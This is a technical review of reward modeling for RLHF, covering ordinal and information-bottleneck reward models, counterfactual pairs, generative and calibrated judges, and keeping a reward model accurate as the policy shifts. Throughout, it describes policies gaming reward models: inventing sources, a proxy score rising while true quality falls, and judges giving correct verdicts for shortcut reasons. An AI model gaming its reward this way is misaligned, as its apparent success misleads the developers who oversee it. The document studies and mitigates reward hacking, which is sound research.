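A reward model can also predict how likely each rating is on a fixed scale, even when the training data contain only preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this without a new head. The developer prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and reads off the probabilities it gives to the nine digits as the next token. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the rating probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, the probability that the preferred one gets the higher rating is

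$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_w(i)\sum_{j<i}p_l(j)$$

and the loss is $-\log P$. Suppose the preferred response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, while the rejected one is equally likely to get a 6 or a 4. A 7 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so $P$ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. The reward is the mean rating, here 6.2 and 5. Taking the most probable digit instead cost 8.7% to 17.5% in performance, mostly because it produced so many ties.

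The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach, in which every response's quality follows a Gumbel distribution of the same shape and only the distribution's position varies. In the ordinal version, the distribution can also have two peaks, as it should when some people love a response and others dislike it.

Training with the ordinal loss produces slightly more accurate reward models than Bradley-Terry training. Replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. This is one of the few comparisons in the literature that change only the loss. In a test on role-playing with a 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinal loss averaged 68.1%, Bradley-Terry with a margin 67.9%, and plain Bradley-Terry 66.3%, so adding a margin to Bradley-Terry gave most of the improvement.

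Training on preferences alone doesn't make these ratings absolute, because the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a 9 and the rejected one a 1 with certainty, even if both are excellent. The paper therefore labels some responses as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put most of the probability on 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. This reduced the calibration error of the 32-billion-parameter model from 10.6% to 5.2%. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks changed by less than 1 point, but the role-playing average rose to 70.2%. An AI system labelled the general data, with light human correction, and these labels were probably noisier than the role-playing ones. The main experiments are all on benchmarks, so the effect on a policy trained with the reward model is unknown.

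### Filtering out irrelevant features

Besides adding information about quality with richer labels, training can remove information that the reward model shouldn't use, such as length. A method called ODIN trains separate heads for length and quality so that the quality score no longer depends on length. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar prompts, ODIN's gold score rose modestly in best-of-n sampling but fell in PPO, where the policy can still exploit features other than length.

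InfoRM, first presented in 2024, doesn't require the developer to name the unwanted feature. It uses the information bottleneck, a general principle for learning compact representations. The reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers $s$ and computes the score from $s$ alone. Training aims to maximize

$$I(s;\text{label})-\beta\,I(s;\text{response})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Mutual information is hard to compute, so methods of this kind optimize an approximation. In its usual form, the model outputs a normal distribution $q(s\mid x,y)$ for each response, draws $s$ from it, and minimizes

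$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley-Terry}}+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The second term is zero if $s$ is pure noise and grows with the amount of detail that $s$ contains. Keeping a feature therefore increases this term, so the model keeps only features that improve its predictions enough to outweigh the increase.

InfoRM's penalty removes only features that don't predict the labels, so if labelers share a preference for longer responses, the reward model would still learn it. InfoRM should help more with accidental patterns. The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments may be an example, because the training labels showed no detectable preference for them.

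Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested the method in policy training in the extended version of the work, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' responses with those of the supervised model, and InfoRM policies had consistently higher win rates than policies trained with a standard reward model. Some of the evaluation therefore depends on one AI judge, and the researchers can't rule out that a bias toward length or style affected its judgments.

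Miao and colleagues also found a use for the compressed representation $s$. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the supervised model's responses in this space. The distance takes account of how much each direction normally varies:

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $s$ for the supervised model. If $s$ follows a normal distribution, $D^2$ has a known distribution, so a developer can calculate the value that $D^2$ has a 1% chance of exceeding, track the share of responses above it, and stop training when that share rises. A penalty on $D^2$ during policy training raised win rates further, but this second gain comes from restraining the policy rather than from better scores.

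### Counterfactual pairs

Developers can also teach the reward model directly which features to ignore by training it on counterfactual pairs, which are two responses that differ in one respect and match in others. If only the quality differs, the better response should be preferred, and the model can't use length or tone to predict the label. If only the style differs, the pair should be labeled a tie. Responses written for other prompts are easy to collect and can be used to make similar pairs. RRM (robust reward model training) adds such pairs to the preference data, so that the model learns to prefer a plain answer to the right question over a long, polished answer to a different one.

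*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) built pairs of answers matched in style for law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to contain one specific flaw while keeping its length and structure. Some rewrites cited unsupported authority, some left out a necessary reasoning step, and some removed caveats the question required. Law students checked all 784 pairs. These pairs and 419 general pairs from an earlier benchmark make up RewardHackBench.

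Eight public reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Their weaknesses varied widely. One 3-billion-parameter model ranked every pair correctly in one of the two categories of broken reasoning, but 79% of the time it scored an answer higher when its caveats were removed. Larger models were not always more accurate, and the 20-billion-parameter model was less accurate than two smaller ones.

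Liu and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on a fifth of the professional pairs (about 157), mixed with general preference data. The second, HARVE, does no training at all and edits the scoring head. For each of the three or four categories on which a reward model did worst, it takes the training pairs that the model got wrong and averages the difference between the flawed and good answers' features. These averages span a subspace of the feature space. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto that subspace, the new head is

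$$w'=w-\alpha P w$$

For the pairs used to compute a direction, this formula multiplies the flawed answers' average lead in score by $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha=1$ removes the lead and a larger $\alpha$ reverses it. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model, and all eight values were above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50. HARVE therefore makes the reward model penalize the features it used to overrate, rather than ignore them. If flawed answers led by 2 points on average, an $\alpha$ of 1.25 would put them 0.5 points behind, and an $\alpha$ of 2.5 would put them 3 points behind.

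The table averages the results of the eight models. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark that tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and ignore misleading style. The RM-Bench figures are for its hard subset.

| Reward models | Targeted categories | Other categories | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned on matched pairs (5:1 mixture) | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
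| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

The paper's text gives average gains of 21.1 points on targeted categories and 2.4 on RM-Bench, but its results for each model average to gains of 24.0 and 5.3. HARVE did much better than fine-tuning on the targeted flaws. Fine-tuning did slightly better on the others, where HARVE lowered the scores of three models. The improvement on RM-Bench suggests that the edit affects more than the categories it was built from. But RM-Bench isn't a fully independent test, because the team considered its results when choosing $\alpha$. One model also accounts for about half of the total gain.

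An analysis of the edited directions supports the earlier point about length. The team estimated a style direction by comparing the features of the longest and shortest good answers. Removing only this direction lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7.

Liu and colleagues did not test the edited models by training a policy with them, and the reversal of sign makes that test important. A head that penalizes answers without caveats may seem very accurate on pairs where caveats are always appropriate, but in reinforcement learning it could teach the policy to add caveats everywhere.

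### Reasoning before the verdict

A scalar reward model must judge a response in one pass through the network, while a generative reward model can count the words, repeat a calculation or compare two responses line by line before it decides. Developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several judgments of the same preference pair, and each receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. An algorithm such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each judgment's reward with the group average, then makes the successful judgments more likely.

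The ordinal-reward paper reproduces results from the Chinese company DeepSeek that allow a comparison between a Bradley-Terry model and a generative model, both with 27 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| PPE, correct answers | 66.7% | 59.8% |

Generating a judgment raised accuracy on two benchmarks and lowered it on two, for an average gain of just over 1 point. The loss on tasks that test correctness is surprising, because a model can check those answers by reasoning.

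Other comparisons are less controlled, and their results vary by benchmark. On JudgeBench, a set of hard problems in knowledge, reasoning, math and code, generative models with 14 to 32 billion parameters have reached 70% to 82%, while older scalar models scored 62% to 65%. But the 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork-Reward-V2 scores about 74% on JudgeBench and about 95% on RM-Bench, where the best generative models score below 90%. Training on millions of carefully filtered pairs can evidently make up for the lack of written reasoning, at least on benchmarks that resemble those pairs.

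Generative models use much more compute, because they may write several hundred tokens per judgment, and some systems sample 8 to 32 judgments and take a vote. Comparing responses two at a time adds to this. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs, so comparing every pair at 300 tokens per judgment would take 8,400 tokens.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward for correct verdicts doesn't depend on what the model wrote before the verdict. With two responses to choose from, guessing earns the full reward half the time, and a superficial rule such as preferring tidy formatting may do much better. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, examines how often this happens, using a measure called rationale consistency.

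It uses preference data in which experts explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate concrete reasons, usually between three and seven. The model under test then listed its five most important reasons, and another language model matched the two lists, giving each match a score between 0 and 1. No reason could count twice, so a model couldn't gain credit for several points with one broad remark. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the model found:

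$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{total match score for pair }k}{\text{number of human reasons for pair }k}$$

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second response for four reasons, including that the first response left out the product's name and went over the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second response. The larger o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons. None of o3-mini's reasons matched; they were about emojis, labels, and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters".

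Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models. The best had a rationale consistency of about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 despite similar accuracy. Scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching, and the models ranked in much the same order on creative-writing data with other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

A model gets no credit for a valid reason that the expert didn't write down, so a low score doesn't prove bad judgment. The paper describes correct verdicts with poor reasons as "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model only appears to share its developers' goals. But the results can be explained without deception if the model learned a shortcut that earns the reward.

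To train against such shortcuts, the team multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, known as average precision:

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}]\times\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{matched}}\frac{\text{matches among the first }k\text{ reasons}}{k}$$

$H$ is the number of human reasons, and $k$ runs over the positions of the model's matched reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons and the model matches two. If these come first and third in its list, the reward is $(1+\tfrac{2}{3})/4=0.42$. If they come fourth and fifth, the reward is 0.16. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

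| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

During training, both versions agreed with the preference labels about equally often, so the measure developers usually watch did not show the difference in their reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.37. With verdicts alone, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other grew from 18% to 62%. On creative writing, which wasn't part of the training data, training on both raised rationale consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.17.

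The team also trained policies with both 30-billion-parameter reward models and tested the policies on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests. On creative writing, the supervised model scored 41.1%, the policy trained with the verdict-only reward model 62.0%, and the policy trained with the other 69.1%. On the hard prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the uncertainty ranges of the last two overlap. This is direct evidence that better reasons in the reward model can improve a policy. The experiment didn't train a policy with a Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't show that generative models are better than Bradley-Terry models. The method also needs written human explanations, which most preference datasets lack.

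### Calibrated judges

A judge doesn't have to write anything to go beyond a preference score. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ask a language model whether a response's final answer is correct and use the probability of "correct" as the reward. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra head, trained to choose among options and not to predict text. It answers the question twice, with the options in both orders, and the average $p$ of the two probabilities goes through a small correction:

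$$r=\sigma\big(a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p)+b\big)$$

The researchers fitted $a=1.04$ and $b=-0.56$ to 1,024 labeled answers from other language models, then kept both values fixed. The correction turns a probability of 0.8 into a reward of 0.71.

The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 5,584 math problems and changed only the reward between runs. One run used the answer key. Another used a coin flip, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at math even with random rewards. A third used the same 27-billion-parameter model without the special head, reading the probability from its ordinary next-token prediction, with the same prompt and kind of correction. The table gives accuracy on 500 test problems.

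| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same base model | 75.5% |
| Decision judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the judge's reward worked as well as training with the answer key, which the judge could not see, and training with a random reward achieved almost nothing, so the reward caused the improvement. The cause of the difference between the two judges is less certain. On the policy's own answers, the decision judge had about half the calibration error of the ordinary judge (0.074 against 0.141), but the resulting policies differed by only 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all right or all wrong, and a better judge makes little difference in those groups.

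The experiment also does not isolate the effect of calibration, because both judges received the correction and no run used the decision judge without it. The correction changes only the gaps between the answers' scores, not their ranking.

The judge's calibration also did not carry over to harder problems. In a second experiment, the policy trained on 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The reward in this run included partial credit, based on a second question about which step contains the first error. A ten-step solution with its first error at step 7 has six good steps, so it earns half of 6/10, or 0.3, in partial credit. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% using the answer key alone and 75.7% using the answer key with partial credit. None of these differences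 was statistically reliable.

The company that built the judge ran these experiments, with one run per reward, a large judge and a small policy. No run used a scalar reward model. In offline tests, the Skywork model was better than the decision judge on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which contain preference comparisons, but worse at recognizing correct answers. The judge used little compute for a generative model, taking 146 of the 340 seconds in each training step on a separate processor.

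### Use in recent models

Recent technical reports, as described by Agnihotri and Kapoor, suggest that large developers are moving toward generative reward models. DeepSeek-V4 (2026) replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that follows a rubric (a written list of criteria), and the policy itself is the judge. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) used rubrics to compare responses in pairs. For Kimi K3 (2026), an agentic judge writes the rubric and ranks the responses in a tournament. If the tournament were a knockout, eight responses would need seven comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

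According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, none of the three reports gives the calibration of its judge's scores. Rubrics, like attribute ratings, break quality into parts, but their criteria can change with the prompt. Using the policy as its own judge removes the need for a separate reward model, and the judge improves whenever the policy does. But the judge also lacks any knowledge the policy lacks, so it will miss errors that come from gaps in the policy's training data.

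## How can a reward model stay accurate as the policy changes?

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy once, on responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. During training, the policy starts to produce new kinds of responses (distribution shift), and the measurement goes out of date because the reward model has to extrapolate to them. Training also favors responses that the reward model overrates, so errors that were rare among the old responses can become common among the new ones.

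### How rare errors become common

Suppose 5% of a policy's responses cite a source that doesn't exist, and people always prefer a response without an invented source to one with an invented source. The reward model ranks responses without invented sources perfectly against each other, but it scores every response with an invented source above all of them. In 90.25% of random pairs, neither response has an invented source, so the reward model ranks the pair correctly. It is wrong on the 9.5% of pairs in which exactly one response has an invented source. If it ranks half of the remaining 0.25% correctly, its ranking accuracy is 90.4%.

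If the developer draws 50 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 92% chance that at least one has an invented source, in which case the reward model will select a response that has one. The reward model is therefore wrong about 92% of the responses it selects. Reinforcement learning can also shift the policy toward responses with invented sources. If 92% of the policy's responses came to have them, the reward model would rank only about 43% of new pairs correctly.

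Rarer errors are harder to notice in advance. If only one response in 1,000 had an invented source, the reward model would be 99.8% accurate on the old pairs, but training could make such responses common.

In an early demonstration, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent to play Atari games. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. In *D2PO* (2024), Singhal, Lambert and colleagues measured accuracy directly by testing a fixed reward model on pairs of responses from the policy in training. The reward model's accuracy fell as the policy trained, at times to about 50%.

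A reward model's accuracy doesn't always decline as the policy changes. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main math experiment, the gap between the judge's average reward and the policy's true accuracy stayed flat throughout training, and the reward never exceeded the true accuracy. But their judge was 16 times the size of the policy, and math answers are either right or wrong, which makes a judge harder to exploit than it would be on open-ended writing.

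Developers can limit the policy's drift with a KL penalty or gradient regularization, or they can update the reward model as the policy changes. An update needs information about the new responses, which can come from old labels on similar responses, new human labels, or outcomes that software can verify.

### Reweighting the old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) introduces OCRM, a method that updates the reward model without collecting new labels. OCRM is for reward models that can't represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited labels, training such a model on the old policy's responses finds the parameters that fit those responses best, but other parameters may fit the new policy's responses better.

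OCRM uses importance weighting, a standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies the loss on each preference pair by

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Preference pairs from an old policy can be weighted so that their expected loss equals the expected loss on pairs from the new policy. To get a pair's weight, divide the new policy's probability of writing each response by the old policy's, then multiply the two ratios. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the preferred response and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times as much. If it is half as likely to write each, the pair counts a quarter as much. The probability of the label cancels out because people's preference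 between two responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on labeled pairs from the supervised policy, then train the policy against it for 100,000 responses.
2. Compute the probability of every old response under the current policy and under the supervised policy, and use these to weight the pairs.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs and labels with the weighted loss.
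4. Train the current policy for another 100,000 responses with the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the start of this stage, where the new reward model should be most accurate.

Steps 2 to 4 can then repeat. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's actions fell as the policy changed, then rose after each retraining. The policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated. Ackermann and colleagues report ranking accuracy only for this toy problem, not for their language models.

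Importance weights become extreme for long responses, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes each token 10% more likely, a 50-token response becomes 117 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of almost 14,000. A few pairs can dominate the training. The paper's bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to the largest weight, and part of it shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs. Offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight would therefore take about 100 times as many pairs.

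For language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights:

$$w'=\left(\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{0.9\,P_{\text{old}}+0.1\,P_{\text{new}}}\right)^{0.001}$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{old}}$ are the numerator and denominator of the earlier fraction. The quantity in brackets can't exceed 10, so the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that is a million times less likely under the new policy still gets a weight of about 0.986. These weights are so close to equal that the reward model's training objective barely changes.

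The policies nevertheless improved. The team used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold model, to label about 278,000 pairs and to evaluate the results. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's response higher than a reference response. Ordinary training used PPO for every policy except the largest, which used GRPO.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
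|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several runs. The win rate of a Pythia 1B policy rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge. Retraining the reward model twice added about 19% to the total training time.

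In a separate single-run comparison, about two thirds of the improvement came from changing the KL penalty and required no change to the reward model. PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but not as much as OCRM.

The weights may not explain the remaining third either. When the team tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, stronger weighting did not consistently improve results. None of these runs set every weight to exactly 1, which would have shown whether retraining helps without reweighting. A retrained model may make somewhat different errors from the previous one, and this alone could stop the policy from exploiting the same errors throughout training.

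OCRM also needs overlap between the old and new responses. A language model gives every response some probability, so the weights are always defined, but reweighting can't add missing examples. If no labeled pair contains an invented source, the reward model won't learn to penalize one. The developer must also know the probability the old policy gave each response, which rules out many public datasets.

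Other methods, such as MetaRM, the meta-learning method from *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, use new responses without human labels. Another, DIAL, adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses after each epoch of PPO. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that DIAL led to faster training and better results on a separate test set. But artificial labels can make results worse. Ackermann and colleagues tested RLP-SPG, which samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as preferred. It did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons, perhaps because the most common answer isn't always the best one.

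### Collecting new labels in rounds

New human labels can correct errors that the old data doesn't reveal. In iterated training, the developer labels responses from the latest policy, retrains the reward model, and trains the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of human labelers, labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.

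Pooling the labels from every round worked best. The extra data alone could have helped, because the first round had only about half of the 2,000 comparisons that reward models needed in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But training on only the latest round's labels also clearly beat the first round with the same number of labels, so newer labels helped too. In the first round, the policy's gold score became negative once it had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that distance, however the team combined the labels.

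Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues reported the gold score and the gap between proxy and gold scores, but not ranking accuracy. They also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had changed enough, so a fresh set of labels stays useful only for a limited time.

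The starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the supervised model in each round was safest. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model had new labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains more generally that errors become hard to correct when the policy stops producing varied responses. If every response cites an invented source, for example, labelers can't show a preference for responses without one.

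OCRM does continue from the current policy, apparently without this problem, possibly because its KL penalty was much stronger. Its coefficient was at least 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, so its policies may never have moved far enough to become hard to correct.

Collecting labels in shorter rounds keeps them closer to the current policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compared several training schedules using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. Offline training collected all the labels on responses from the original policy. Periodic training collected 25,600 labels per round, then retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch. Online training updated both models after every 64 labels.

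The paper's best method, which was online, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the policy that offline training produced with 200,000. Newer labels account for only part of this gain, because the method also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to choose which responses to label. The paper projects a thousandfold reduction in labels at the million-label scale, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiment. The labels and the evaluation both came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the experiment doesn't show how well the policy would satisfy people.

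Frequent relabeling can also require changes to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues prevented with a small change to the policy update. If the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B, the usual update gives A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of -0.2, pushing A's probability up and B's down. They added a small positive number to both weights, which pushes the policy slightly toward everything it writes.

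In D2PO, people or a stronger model label a few pairs from the current policy, and the reward model is updated on those labels and then labels many more pairs. Singhal and colleagues started with 1,600 labels and added between 1,000 and 4,000 during training. On two synthetic tasks, D2PO gave higher gold rewards than using the same number of gold labels to train the policy directly, and on a third it reached the maximum reward sooner.

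### Training the reward model and policy together

Some tasks have outcomes that software can check, so a developer can update the reward model continuously without human labels. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train a generative reward model to judge the individual steps of a long task, such as changing a setting on a computer. The task's final outcome $O$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward model judges each step three times, and each judgment $S_j$ is 1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. The policy's reward for the step, and the reward model's own reward for each judgment, are

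$$R=O+\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}S_j,\qquad R_j=R\,S_j$$

Suppose the task fails, and two of the three judgments of a step are favorable. The policy's reward for the step is −1 + 1/3, or −0.67. The two favorable judgments also receive −0.67, while the unfavorable one receives 0.67, so the reward model learns to rate the step lower. This would be a mistake if the step was good and a later one caused the failure. Over many attempts, such mistakes should partly cancel, because good steps occur more often in successful attempts.

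The table compares a fixed reward model with a jointly trained one. In the last row, the system also makes tasks easier or harder to suit the policy. Step accuracy is the reward model's agreement with the majority vote of a stronger language model.

| Training | Computer tasks: policy success | Computer tasks: step accuracy | Text game: policy success | Text game: step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
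| None | 40.4% | 86.0% | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Policy only | 48.3% | 86.0% | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6% | 88.7% | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 91.3% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Joint training improved both models, but it added only 1.3 points to the policy's success on computer tasks, compared with 4.5 points on the text game. On coding problems, where the reward model writes tests for the policy's programs, the tests' accuracy at identifying correct code rose from 19.6% to 37.9% on one benchmark, while the policy's accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%. These results show that joint training improved the reward model. They don't measure how much accuracy a fixed reward model loses as the policy changes, because the comparison lists the same accuracy for it before and after policy training.

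In the math experiments in *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained with a fixed reward model dropped from 58% accuracy to below 52% around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum of 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and the policy finished with 58.05% accuracy. Training with a rule that checked the answers also avoided the drop in accuracy.

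Qualities such as tact and clarity have no verifiable outcomes. For these, a system that generates its own rewards still needs outside preference data, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey also warns that a policy and reward model trained together can converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

Developers can instead leave the reward model unchanged and add penalties for its errors as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this with a method called Dynalize, in which a separate language model looks for signs of reward hacking in the responses that training is reinforcing. The language model writes a description of each pattern it finds, and a judge penalizes later responses that match. The system drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it.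 Dynalize doesn't need new human labels or verifiable outcomes, but the language model has to recognize the problem. It could easily notice repeated phrases but might need a search engine to discover that a cited source doesn't exist.

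## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Ranking accuracy predicts fairly well how useful a reward model will be for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. It predicts usefulness less reliably for reinforcement learning, where the result also depends on the gaps between the scores and on which responses the policy is likely to generate. A policy can therefore improve more slowly with a very accurate reward model than with a less accurate one.

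### How well accuracy predicts results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The team optimized a policy against every reward model, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty, and calculated how much of the possible gain each proxy delivered:

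$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy's gold score is 1, and training raises it to 3 with the gold model but only to 2.5 with the proxy. Training on the proxy then achieves 75% of the gain from training on the gold model.

The rank correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, although correlations of this size are substantial by most standards. Their finding that proxies of similar accuracy delivered quite different shares of the gain is better evidence against relying on accuracy. With PPO, the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for a proxy whose policy always came second.

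Under the random-error model that Gao and colleagues considered, accuracy would be enough to predict the result. A reward model with ranking accuracy $a$ would convert this share of every point gained on the proxy into true quality:

$$\text{share}=\sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The share is 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75%, and 90% at 90%. Wen and colleagues found clear exceptions to this relationship in their best-of-n results. The gold score hardly fell as optimization continued with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy.

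In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between the two uses of a reward model. In most of their benchmark, the reward model must score the one correct response highest of four, so guessing yields 25%. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions on math, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

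They then used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table gives the range of results for each group of reward models. (The best-of-16 tests used a different set of tasks, so only the comparison within each column is meaningful.)

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
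|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, prompts like the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from a Llama model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

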